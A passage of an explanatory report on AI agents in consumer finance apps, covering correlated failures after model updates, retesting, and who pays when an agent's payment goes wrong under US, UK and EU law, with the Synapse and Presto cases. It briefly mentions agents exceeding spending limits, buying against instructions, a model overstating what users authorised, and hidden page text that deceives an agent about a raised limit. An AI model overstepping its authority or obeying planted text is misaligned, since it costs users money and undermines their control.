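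Shared failures also increase the total loss on a bad day. With a million users and five million actions a day, independent failures would number about 500 a day, almost always between 430 and 570, and a support team could plan for that. Now suppose the agent works without failure for 364 days a year, but on the remaining day a model update makes it misread dates, and 182,500 users lose £2,000 each on the same morning. The expected loss is still £365 per user per year, but the app maker faces £365 million in losses at once and perhaps can't refund anyone.

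An assessor can't estimate the chance of such a day from an app's clean record. It is more useful to check whether the app maker can switch the agent off within minutes, and whether its caps apply to all users combined as well as to each user. A rule that pauses all transfers when the daily total reaches three times its normal level would prevent most of the losses in this example.

### What system cards report and app makers leave out

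A model's system card is the best public source on its weaknesses, but it wasn't written for customers of a budgeting app. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the latest Anthropic card section by section, under headings that include biological threats, hacking, prompt injection, impossible tasks, honesty and sandbox escapes. None of the headings is about payments or household budgets. The card can suggest what to test in a money app, but it doesn't include the app's failure rate.

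The cards do show that developers sometimes correct a model's weakness through their own chatbot's instructions and leave the model itself unchanged. Anthropic acknowledged several weaknesses in Mythos 5 and Fable 5, some of them in child safety. It said that it had largely dealt with them by updating the instructions for claude.ai, its own chatbot, and was working on fixing them through training in future models. A toy maker that rents one of these models doesn't automatically get those instructions. Similarly, according to its card, Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in tests on claude.ai than in tests through the API with no added instructions. So a parent who has tried the developer's chatbot and found it sensible may be too optimistic about a toy that uses the same model.

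Cards also compare models. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 does better than Sonnet 4.6 on most of its tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) but falls short of recent Opus and Mythos models. An app maker may have good reasons to choose Sonnet, such as speed or price, and for many jobs the difference won't matter. But the app's customers won't see the comparison or know which model the app maker chose.

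*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often don't share the details of their risk assessments, which partly excuses app makers for passing on so little. But a system card is public, so an app maker can read it, pick out the few weaknesses that matter for its product, and publish what it did about each one. For an agent that moves money, the finding that Mythos 5.1 sometimes overstated what users had authorised would belong at the top of that list.

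### When to test again

An update can change an agent's behaviour even if the model's name hardly changes. Allouah and colleagues reran their shopping trials after Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The agent now favoured the top row instead of the bottom row, and its purchases had shifted substantially from some products to others. The absence of failures in an app running one version is therefore weak evidence of how the app will behave with the next.

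Piorkowski and colleagues propose assessing the model, its instructions, its data, the task and the setting separately, and reusing the results for any part that hasn't changed. This works well for estimating the most an agent can lose, for example, because that depends on its permissions and not on its model. It works less well for the app maker's instructions, because a sentence that restrained the old model may have little effect on the new one. The researchers illustrate the framework with an example but don't test whether it catches real problems.

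For a money app, a reasonable schedule would be:

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The model or its version, including any backup model | Every risky situation, and resistance to hidden text |
| The model's effort setting | Every risky situation, especially those with missing information |
| The app's instructions or filters | The problem they were meant to fix, and a sample of everything else |
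| A permission or tool | The largest possible loss, and every situation in which the agent could use it |

Backup models are easy to overlook because the developer may supply them automatically. Pogorelec reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic answers with an older Opus model. A request to move savings should almost never trigger this. In early tests, version 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than version 5.1, so even a minor update can noticeably change what users get.

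When failures are rare, even a doubling of the failure rate can be hard to detect by retesting. Suppose an update raises the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. In 30,000 ordinary trials, the tester would expect six failures instead of three, but the old model would produce six or more by chance about 8% of the time. Testing only the risky situations makes the change much easier to see. If the agent used to get 2% of them wrong and now gets 4% wrong, 2,000 trials would produce about 80 failures instead of 40, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

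The app maker can also give the new model to 1% of its users first. If the app has a million users, this group produces 50,000 actions a day, enough to detect a tenfold increase in failures within a day but not a doubling. Outsiders may not hear about the update, so they should repeat a small, fixed set of tests every month and run a fingerprint check where the app allows one.

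## Find out who pays for a wrong payment

An agent's permissions limit how much a user can lose at first. How much she gets back depends on how she paid, what her contracts say and sometimes why the agent made the mistake.

Suppose a user in the US tells a shopping agent, "Buy six dining chairs, up to $300." The agent buys six chairs at $300 each and pays $100 for delivery without showing her an approval screen, so $1,900 leaves her account. She meant $300 for the whole set. At least four things could have happened:

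| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| The agent exceeded its instructions | It understood that $300 was the limit for the whole order and bought the chairs anyway |
| The agent misunderstood its instructions | It took $300 as the limit for each chair |
| A third party deceived the agent | Hidden text on the seller's page told it that the user had raised her limit |
| The app was faulty | The app's code lost the limit between the search and the payment |

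She sees the same $1,900 charge in every case. If the shop accepts returns, the easiest remedy is to send the chairs back, and she loses only the postage. If it doesn't, she has to claim the money from her bank, her card issuer or the app maker.

### Debit cards and Regulation E

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit card payments and most other electronic payments from US consumers' bank accounts. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank must bear most of the loss. The customer bears at most $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning that it is missing, and usually at most $500 if she takes longer. If she waits more than 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the payment, she may also have to bear any later losses that a prompt report would have prevented.

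A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person an "access device", meaning a card, code or other way into the account, the bank can treat the person's transfers as authorised until the consumer tells it that they no longer are.

The user can argue that she authorised $300, not $1,900. But the six chairs she received are a benefit, and Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, expects the no-benefit test to be an obstacle for consumers in disputes like this. Her case would be stronger if she had refused the delivery.

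The exception is a bigger problem, because she gave the app her card details so that it could pay for things. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given, unless they have already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If she had lent the card to her brother for $300 of shopping and he had spent $1,900, her bank would not have to refund her. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by a US law firm, applies the same rule to a third party that is "human or AI" and calls the question largely settled. On that reading, the bank would be responsible only if the customer had already withdrawn the agent's authority or the bank had broken its own security procedures.

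Telling the bank still protects her against later payments. Suppose the agent orders a $400 table two days after the chairs. If she has already told the bank that the agent may no longer pay for anything, the $400 is unauthorised. If she has only disconnected the agent in the app, the bank has had no notice. Banks may also claim some time to react. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) treats a human delegate's transactions as authorised until the bank has had a "reasonable opportunity" to act on the customer's message. She should therefore disconnect the agent and contact the bank, note the time she did so, and ask for a new card number.

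### Whether software counts as a person

The exception applies to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organisation. An AI model is neither, so the user could argue that the exception doesn't cover it.

The bank has two good replies. The first is that she gave her card details to an organisation, the company that runs the agent. This reply is weaker if she runs an open-source agent on her own laptop, because then no outside company has them. The second is that her own claim also needs a "person", since a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer started it. If the agent is just software, it looks like a tool she used to make the payment herself, like a web browser.

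She would therefore have to argue that the app maker started the payment but that she never gave it an access device. Payment tokens might help her, because an agent that pays with a token never receives her real card number. But she asked for the token so that the agent could spend her money, and a court could easily decide that this counts as giving the app maker an access device.

Lande also raises the possibility that the app maker fraudulently induced her to hand over her card. Regulation E protects people when a thief obtains their card details by fraud, so it should protect someone who gave them to a fake shopping app. The argument is much weaker against an honest company whose agent made a mistake. Regulation E also lets customers dispute an "incorrect" transfer, but here the bank sent the amount the agent requested.

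Lawyers who advise the industry disagree about how liable banks are. Lande, who writes for banks, warns that agents could "dramatically increase" their liability under Regulation E. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) says it is uncertain how the law applies to agents, but warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes. Goodwin's view seems the strongest for the chairs, because that case is so similar to the example of the relative who overspends. No leading court case has settled the matter. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits.

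### What the banks' new terms change

Banks responded in 2026 by restricting agents and rewriting their contracts. Bank of America said in October that it would keep its limits on agents until it had worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). The bank also wants a human to approve any money leaving an account.

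In November, Citi changed its online terms so that anything an outside agent does with a customer's access counts as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent. PNC and Citizens made similar changes, as 송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. Under terms that took effect on 24 November, Wells Fargo may treat a request from an outside AI tool as the customer's own, and may block such tools (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, points out that the banks tightened these terms while building their own AI assistants.

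The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act voids any contract term that waives a consumer's rights under it. If the exception for access devices already covers the chairs, the new terms make little difference to that dispute. They matter more after a hack. If a thief stole the user's login from the agent's maker and emptied her account, she would have a strong argument that the payment was unauthorised, whatever Citi's terms say, because the thief started the transfer and she never gave the thief access. But a customer who reads those terms may assume she has no claim and never make one.

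State officials have started to examine banks' new terms. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported the scrutiny on 7 December, and its *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported a day later that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who give AI agents access to their accounts.

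Arbitration clauses in these contracts may delay court rulings. Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to binding arbitration and bars class actions. A private arbitrator's decision in a $1,900 dispute wouldn't bind any court.

### What the app maker may owe

Regulation E places duties on some apps as well as on banks. It covers a company that holds a consumer's account, or that issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers. A separate rule covers some providers that issue an access device for an account at a bank they have no agreement with.

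These rules probably don't cover an agent that enters the user's existing card number at a shop's checkout, because its maker neither holds her money nor issues her a card. They are much more likely to cover a company that gives her a debit card linked to her bank account or holds her money in a wallet, although the Consumer Bankers Association warns that federal protections may not apply to some or all cryptocurrency payments.

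If Regulation E covers the app maker, the user can report the error to it directly. The app maker then generally has ten business days to investigate, or 45 calendar days if it provisionally refunds her. She could also argue that the transfer was incorrect, because she told the app maker to spend at most $300 and it sent $1,900. That argument is much stronger against the app maker than against a bank that never saw her instruction.

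In Britain, an app normally needs FCA authorisation to start payments directly from a customer's bank account, but it may not need it if it only stores a card and uses it at ordinary shops.

An app maker that payment law doesn't cover can still owe a user money under its contract or the general law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. Goodwin considers this the real legal risk, because US payment statutes don't settle disputes between a user and the company that provides her AI agent. The result would depend on what the user told the agent, how it interpreted her instructions and what records exist.

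Goodwin gives the example of an agent that follows every instruction but books a flight with only an hour's connection, during which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck her bags. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition, while the provider could reply that she never asked for a longer connection. The app maker could avoid some of these disputes by asking users to approve each purchase and its terms, but Goodwin concedes that this would make the product less attractive.

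A user might also expect her agent to put her interests first, as a trustee or lawyer must. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium in autumn 2025 worried that it may be unclear under existing law when an agent's developer owes such a duty. An app maker that earns commission from the chair shop could then have a conflict of interest without clearly breaking the law.

An assessor should read the app's terms to see whether the company promises to refund spending above the user's limit and whether it caps its liability. If the terms limit claims to the fees paid in the last 12 months, a user who pays $20 a month can recover at most $240, unless a court refuses to enforce the cap.

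### Credit cards and the networks' rules

In the US, Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a payment isn't unauthorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the cardholder gave others good reason to think the person could act for her. The agent had her card and her delivery address, so the shop had no obvious reason to doubt the order. Goodwin thinks this standard arguably covers an agent that goes beyond what the user allowed.

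If she pays by credit card, Regulation Z also lets her dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. She can refuse the chairs when they arrive and write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer then has to investigate. Goodwin expects that the shop will bear the loss in practice if the issuer decides in her favour.

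The shop has a fair defence, since it delivered what the agent ordered. Goodwin warns that some customers will use this rule to reverse purchases they merely regret. A small shop would then pay for a mistake that the app maker could have prevented, while a large retailer may be able to negotiate a contract that makes the app maker cover such losses. Still, the user has a better chance of recovering her money with a credit card than with a debit card.

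Visa, Mastercard and other card networks also have private rules that go further than the law. Their "zero liability" promises cover both debit and credit cards, but only for unauthorised transactions, so it again matters whether the agent had authority to pay. *The Next AI Frontier*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the issuer refunds the cardholder and can then recover the money from the shop's bank, and ultimately from the shop, unless the shop can show that the payment was properly authorised. A shop without good evidence may therefore lose a dispute that the cardholder would not have won in court.

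According to Goodwin, Visa requires providers of AI payment agents to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce her limits and keep records. An app maker that follows these rules can probably avoid fines from Visa, but a user can still sue it for breaking her $300 limit.

How the agent pays can matter as much as what it buys:

| Payment method | Her best claim against the bank or card issuer | Main obstacle |
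|---|---|---|
| Debit card | The transfer was unauthorised | She gave the agent access |
| Credit card | She did not accept the goods | The shop sent what the agent ordered |
| Wire transfer | The bank ignored the agreed security procedure | If the bank followed it in good faith, the customer usually has to pay |
| Stablecoin (a cryptocurrency tied to a currency such as the dollar) | Possibly none | Federal consumer protections may not apply |

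The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may choose newer payment systems because they cost less, and that the user may not realise she has lost her card protections. The association represents banks that earn fees from card payments, so it has an interest in making the alternatives look risky. But the concern is reasonable, and an assessor should check whether the user can restrict the agent to one card.

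### Section 75 and the ombudsman in Britain

In Britain, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card provider liable along with the seller if the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents the goods. It covers items that cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The customer can claim from the card provider even if the seller has gone bankrupt.

Section 75 depends on a chain linking the customer (the debtor), the card provider (the creditor) and the shop (the supplier). The consumer group Which? (2026) warned the FCA in March that a bank might argue an outside shopping agent breaks this chain. Banks can already make this argument about some PayPal purchases, where an unconnected company handles the payment between the customer and the shop.

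Whether the argument works probably depends on who receives the card payment. If the agent enters the customer's card at the shop's own checkout, the links are the same as in any online purchase. If the app maker charges her card and then pays the shop from its own account, the card provider has paid the app maker, and the link to the shop may be broken. An assessor can check this by making a small purchase and seeing whose name appears on the card statement, though it may be the name of a payment company the shop uses.

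An unbroken chain would help if the chairs arrived damaged or never arrived. It probably wouldn't help with the overspending, because a shop that supplies what the agent ordered hasn't broken its contract.

A claim against the app maker fits the overspending better. Which? points out that the people or companies that deploy and control an AI system remain responsible for it under UK law. The Consumer Rights Act also requires a trader to provide a service with reasonable care and skill. Letting an agent spend £1,900 despite a clear £300 limit looks like a breach of that duty, though a court might be more lenient if the instruction was ambiguous.

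The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms for free, can't hear every complaint of this kind. In its response to the Mills Review, it said that financial "advice" from unregulated AI platforms falls outside its remit (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2026). A shopping app that provides no regulated financial service would probably fall outside it too. The customer could complain to the ombudsman about a card provider that rejects her Section 75 claim, but she might have to take the app maker to court. A Starling customer is better placed, because her bank runs both the assistant and the account.

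By February 2026, the ombudsman had received very few complaints about firms' use of AI. It asked the FCA to clarify what records firms must keep and how they should handle disputes in which no human was involved.

British banks must reimburse many customers whom a fraudster has tricked into sending a bank transfer, but a bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent. Which? fears that some banks will treat the use of an agent as gross negligence, and wants regulators to issue guidance. It also says that victims of investment scams were reimbursed in only 50% of cases in 2024, compared with 88% for bank transfer scams overall. One reason is that the money often goes to foreign accounts or cryptocurrency wallets, which the scheme may not cover. A user whose agent invests her money with a fraudster could also be left without reimbursement for this reason.

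### What Google's Agent Payments Protocol records

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a shared technical standard for recording what a user allowed an agent to buy. It would create two main records for the chairs:

1. The Intent Mandate records the user's instructions, including such details as the price limit, preferred shops and whether the purchase must be refundable.
2. The Cart Mandate records the actual purchase. Either the user approves it, or the agent makes it within the limits already set.

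Each record has a cryptographic signature, so an investigator can check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. If the Intent Mandate gives a $300 total and the Cart Mandate shows $1,900, the agent exceeded its instructions. If the Intent Mandate gives $300 per chair, the two records match and the purchase looks correct, though it isn't what she meant. Showing her the completed Intent Mandate before the agent starts shopping would give her a chance to notice the mistake.

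In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines someone who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway. The shop has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Even if all three records are accurate, none of them connects the charge to that task. The agent may also have used a token that the user approved weeks earlier, and the shop can't see that today's instruction is different.

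Luitel argues that a good system would link the user's account, the agent and the task, set limits for that task, and connect the records across all the companies. It would also make later changes detectable and check the limits before each action. That check matters most to the user because it could prevent the $1,900 payment.

Even a perfect record doesn't settle who pays. If it proves that the agent ignored her $300 limit, her bank can still argue that, under Regulation E, she gave the agent access and must bear the loss when the agent exceeds its authority. The same record would be excellent evidence against the app maker, and the shop could use the Cart Mandate to show that it supplied the right chairs.

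### How the cause affects the claim

The cause of the mistake often matters little in a claim against the bank but a great deal in a claim against the app maker.

| Cause | Useful evidence | Most promising claim |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded instructions | A clear $300 total in the chat, followed by a $1,900 order | App maker, for breaking an agreed limit |
| Misunderstood instructions | The full conversation and any summary the user approved | App maker, but the user may have to share the loss |
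| Deceived by a third party | A saved copy of the page and the agent's log | The fraudster if she can find them, otherwise the card issuer or app maker |
| Faulty app | The app's code and logs, or similar reports from other users | App maker, for a defective service |

Misunderstandings are the hardest to judge. "Six dining chairs, up to $300" has two reasonable meanings, and a careful human assistant would have asked the user which one she meant. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of someone who asks for five apples and receives five pounds, or about 20 apples. Fifteen extra apples are a minor expense, but the user's ambiguous instruction about the chairs cost her $1,600 more than she intended. The larger the possible difference in cost, the stronger the case that the app should have asked.

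Two kinds of fraud can look alike to the victim. If a criminal builds a fake shopping app and the user gives it her card, she has a good claim that the payments were unauthorised. If she uses a real app and a criminal's website tricks its agent, her bank can argue that she authorised the payments by giving an honest company access. She might still win a credit card dispute if the goods never arrive. Her claim against the app maker would be stronger if the attack was well known and the company had done nothing to prevent it.

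An app fault can be the easiest case to prove once the logs are available, because they show whether the code checked the limit. But the app maker holds the logs. The user should save the conversation, the order confirmation and screenshots of her settings before she disconnects the agent, because that may delete some of the evidence.

### Proposals to change who pays

US politicians discussed these disputes several times in 2026 but didn't settle them. At a June hearing, Representative Bill Foster asked about legal certainty when an agent makes an unauthorised payment. Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, agreed that Congress and regulators should consider the question (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Bank Policy Institute*, 2026). Lawmakers returned to the subject in September (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money*, 2026).

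The most relevant bill is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July. It covers agents that act for a user with limited and revocable authority, and would generally require them to keep real-time records. It would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology identify or develop standards for proving what a user authorised. Luitel objects that the bill doesn't expressly require records that connect the companies. Better records would help the user prove her case, but she would also need a rule requiring someone to refund her.

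The Consumer Bankers Association thinks immediate federal changes are unlikely and may be unnecessary. It suggests private rules that would bind developers, shops and banks. The card networks' zero liability promises show that such rules can work. But companies can avoid private rules by using a different payment system. The agents that most need refunds may end up using a cheaper system that doesn't offer them.

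New York officials are more inclined to protect users. Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of the state's financial regulator, wants to preserve long-standing consumer protections as AI use grows, according to *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026). *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney went further at a banking conference in November, saying AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

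There is a good case for the attorney's proposal. The app maker can put a spending limit in ordinary code, test it, and spread the cost of rare failures across all its users, while the user can do little except watch her account. If the app maker rents its model, the proposal would also give it a reason to demand better test results from the model developer. Some users might become careless or make false claims, but signed records would help catch those who had approved the higher price.

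A right to a refund is worth little if the app maker can't pay, and one bad update could bring more claims than the company can afford. A rule that makes app makers liable would therefore work better if it also required them to have insurance or a reserve large enough to cover many claims on the same day.

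## Find out who answers for a product sold under another name

When a supermarket sells an own-brand kettle, another company usually made it, and the buyer may never learn which one. If the kettle burns her, product law in the EU and much of the US lets her hold the supermarket liable as if it had made the kettle. The same idea could make an app company liable for a model it did not build. But these rules mainly cover injuries and damaged property, so they offer much less help to someone whose app lost her money.

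### The US apparent-manufacturer doctrine

US lawyers call this idea the apparent-manufacturer doctrine. Its standard wording is in section 400 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of case law that many courts follow. Under that section, anyone who sells another firm's "chattel" (a movable object) as his own product is "subject to the same liability as though he were its manufacturer".

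Each state decides whether to adopt the doctrine. The Washington Supreme Court did so in *Rublee v. Carrier* (2018), joining what it called the clear majority of states. Vernon Rublee had died of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, and his widow sued to hold Pfizer liable for the asbestos products that caused it. The court sent the case back because a reasonable consumer might have believed that Pfizer made the products. Goldberg Segalla's *Washington State Adopts Apparent Manufacturer Theory of Liability* explains that a lower court had considered only what a sophisticated industrial buyer would have believed.

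The choice of viewpoint would matter for wrappers too, because a software engineer may guess that a small budgeting app runs on another company's model, while an ordinary user may assume that the company named on the screen built everything.

Other states may not apply the doctrine. The Michigan Court of Appeals declined to adopt it in *Seasword v Hilti, Inc* (1994), a case about a drill. Apps raise a further difficulty because US courts have not settled whether software is a product. Most US courts also reject product liability claims for purely financial losses, which they leave to contract law.

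An app maker could weaken a legal claim against it by naming the model's developer so clearly that no reasonable customer would be misled about who made the model. It would still be responsible for the parts it built, such as the instructions and filters.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Under the own-name rule in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, a company counts as a manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name or trademark on a product. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it develops a product or has someone else design it, which would cover most app makers anyway. The own-name rule matters most when a firm adds only its logo, as when a shop sells another company's finished chatbot toy under its own brand.

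The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the date from 9 December. An older app can also come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially, for instance by adding an unplanned function that creates a new danger.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. A model inside an app is a component. If a defective model makes the app defective, an injured person can claim from the app maker, the model developer or both. She has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

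Suppose a talking toy bear tells a seven-year-old how to light a match, and she burns her hand. Her parents could claim against both the toy maker and the model developer. A warning on the box would not protect the toy maker from liability, because a warning can't make a defective product safe. The developer would not be liable if it could prove that the defect came from the toy's design, for example because the toy maker had left out a filter.

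Both companies might argue that the harm came from information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The preamble gives media files and e-books as examples. A bear that composes its answers as it talks seems closer to software than to a book. Under the preamble, a manufacturer also stays liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Until the courts decide, the family's claim is less certain than one for an exploding battery.

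The rules on evidence could help the family, who can't see the toy's instructions or logs. Once their claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the burn, is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

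The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. If an app maker uses a free open-weight model, it could therefore be the only company the family can claim from.

### Why the directive rarely covers lost money

The directive covers personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for work. It also covers the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages after an injury. The preamble excludes "pure economic loss", meaning financial loss without any such damage.

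| Failure | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A toy's advice leads a child to burn her hand | Probably, as a personal injury |
| An app deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| A money app moves the rent money into savings | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An app exposes private conversations | Not under this directive, though data protection law may apply |
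| A financial loss causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Possibly, but probably only for the illness |

In the last case, the user might recover the cost of therapy and lost wages. The directive would not cover the £9,000 that the agent lost, because the illness did not cause that loss. To recover that money, she would have to rely on payment law or her contract with the app maker.

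The exclusion has a reasonable purpose. Without it, a software fault that delayed thousands of business deals could expose a company to almost unlimited claims, even if it had not been careless. But the exclusion also means a wrapper can pass every product-safety test and still cause a large loss that this law does not cover.

### How Synapse lost track of customers' money

In 2024, thousands of Americans lost access to their savings after Synapse Financial Technologies, a company that connected their finance apps to banks, failed. Synapse did not use AI to manage their money, but its collapse shows how little users can learn from an app's brand about who is responsible.

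Synapse supplied the software that linked apps such as Yotta and Juno to banks. Juno advertised a "complete bank replacement" and told customers that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured their cash, according to *D R CapitalJ Inc. dba Juno* (2025), from California's financial regulator, the DFPI. Yotta customers had account numbers from Evolve Bank & Trust, an FDIC-insured bank. In October 2023, Yotta told them it would open accounts for them at Synapse Brokerage, a Synapse subsidiary. They kept their Evolve numbers, according to the DFPI's *Consent Order Yotta Technologies Inc* (2026), so a customer who checked her account number could easily have thought her money was still at Evolve.

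The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, later sued Synapse. The CFPB's *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) describes a new cash programme that split the work among several companies:

| Company | Role in the programme |
|---|---|
| The finance app | Showed customers their balances and took their requests |
| Synapse | Directed the transfers and recorded whose money was where |
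| Synapse Brokerage | Received deposits and placed them with banks in its own name, for the customers' benefit |
| AMG and other banks | Held the customers' money in pooled accounts |
| Evolve | Processed debit card payments and received wages |
| Lineage | Sent out transfers on Synapse's instructions |

In a pooled account, a bank might know that it holds $10 million for an app's customers without knowing that $10,000 of it belongs to one saver. The bank needs an accurate ledger to know each customer's share, and Synapse was responsible for tracking the money across all these companies. If Synapse's ledger was wrong, a customer could see the right balance in her app while the banks held too little to pay it.

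By September 2023, Synapse and Evolve knew that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than Synapse's records showed. Each blamed the other. Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024 and found a possible buyer, but the buyer insisted that the two companies first resolve the deficit, and they couldn't.

On 11 May, Evolve lost access to Synapse's online dashboard, which showed customers' balances and transactions. Synapse had also stopped sending its daily ledger reports. Evolve and Lineage froze all activity, so customers could not use their cards, pay bills or receive wages. Some later reported that they couldn't afford food or rent. In some cases, the banks took more than eight months to work out what they owed to whom. PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report* lists some of the reasons: one customer's money could be at several banks,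 and Synapse had made large transfers between banks without clearly recording whose money it was moving.

An outside audit would not have warned customers. Mikula (2025) reports in *CFPB Allocates $46 Million To Synapse/Evolve Victims In First-Ever Fintech Bailout* that Evolve's auditors gave it clean opinions for every year from 2021 to 2024. Yet in November 2022, Evolve and Synapse staff were discussing differences of hundreds of millions of dollars between the two companies' records. An audit of a bank's accounts isn't designed to check that every customer of every connected app can get their money back.

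### The shortfall and the missing insurance

Nobody has established exactly how much money is missing. The CFPB uses the bankruptcy trustee's estimate of $60 million to $90 million. Early court filings put the total owed to customers at about $265 million and the amount held by the banks at $219 million, a gap of $46 million. Mikula cites a regulatory case that puts one bank's discrepancy, apparently Evolve's, at about $92 million.

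On the lowest of these figures, about 17% of the money was missing. Customers did not share the loss equally. If each had lost the same percentage, someone with $10,000 would have lost about $1,740. One Yotta saver waited months to hear about her savings and then learned that she would receive just $500, according to Fortune (2025).

FDIC insurance repays depositors when an insured bank fails. Synapse wasn't a bank, and the banks that held the money stayed open. FinTech Global's *Yotta Technologies fined $1m over false FDIC claims* blames the transfer of accounts to Synapse Brokerage, which had no FDIC protection. That is only part of the explanation, because the brokerage was supposed to pass the money on to insured banks. Even at those banks, the insurance would not have covered a mismatch between their records and Synapse's, because no bank had failed.

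Compensation has been slow. In September 2025, a court approved a judgment against Synapse that included a $1 penalty, which let the CFPB use its victims' fund, according to the agency's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc* page. In November, the agency allocated $46,248,291 to Synapse's victims. That is close to the smallest estimate of the shortfall, though Mikula warns that this may be a coincidence. The fund had $47.3 million available on 30 September, according to the CFPB (2026), so the agency may have allocated almost everything it had.

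American Banker's *Synapse bankruptcy dismissed, CFPB may start paying victims* reports that the bankruptcy court also dismissed Synapse's case, which led some observers to doubt that the CFPB would pay. As of May 2026, customers could not yet file claims, according to California DFPI's *Notice to California Yotta Customers* (2026). In earlier CFPB cases, the first payment came an average of 682 days after the final judgment. At that pace, Synapse's customers would first be paid in late July 2027, more than three years after the freeze.

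California fined Yotta $1 million in May 2026. Banking Dive reports that the state was the first regulator to fine the app over Synapse's collapse. Yotta had given about 18,000 Californians false assurances about FDIC insurance. Before the app moved its customers' money to Synapse, Yotta's chief executive had privately predicted that Synapse would make a mess of everything, according to American Banker's *California fines Yotta $1M for deceiving savers*. In July, Lineage Bank agreed to a consent order with the FDIC, according to PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026).

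### How far the comparison with AI apps holds

Yotta and a typical AI wrapper both depend on a supplier that customers have little reason to know about. The app maker may know of weaknesses it doesn't disclose, and the supplier can stop the whole product from working. When something goes wrong, the companies can blame each other while the customer waits.

But a model developer usually has much less control over the money than Synapse did. If a model behind Starling's assistant stopped working, customers could no longer ask it to move their savings, but Starling would still have an accurate record of every account. If an agent transfers £400 on the wrong day, the transfer appears on the bank statement. Synapse's customers had no such check, because the app could show a wrong balance with no sign of an error.

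Synapse also failed at a different kind of task, bookkeeping, which ordinary software can do well if companies compare their records every day. Those comparisons won't catch a model's mistake about how much a user can spare, because the model can make it even when every ledger is right.

The comparison is closest for an AI app that also holds users' money, for example in an agent's wallet. An assessor should find out which bank holds the cash, in whose name, and who records each user's share. The best sign is that users can see their own balances directly at the bank. An FDIC logo in the app is much weaker evidence, because FDIC insurance does not cover the failure of a company between the app and the bank.

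### Presto's undisclosed supplier

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, has acted against Presto Automation for presenting another firm's AI as its own. Presto sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC, every unit in commercial use from November 2021 to September 2022 ran on speech technology from another company, Hi Auto. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) quotes Presto filings that called it "our technology". One press release mentioned a partnership with Hi Auto but did not make clear that Presto depended on it.

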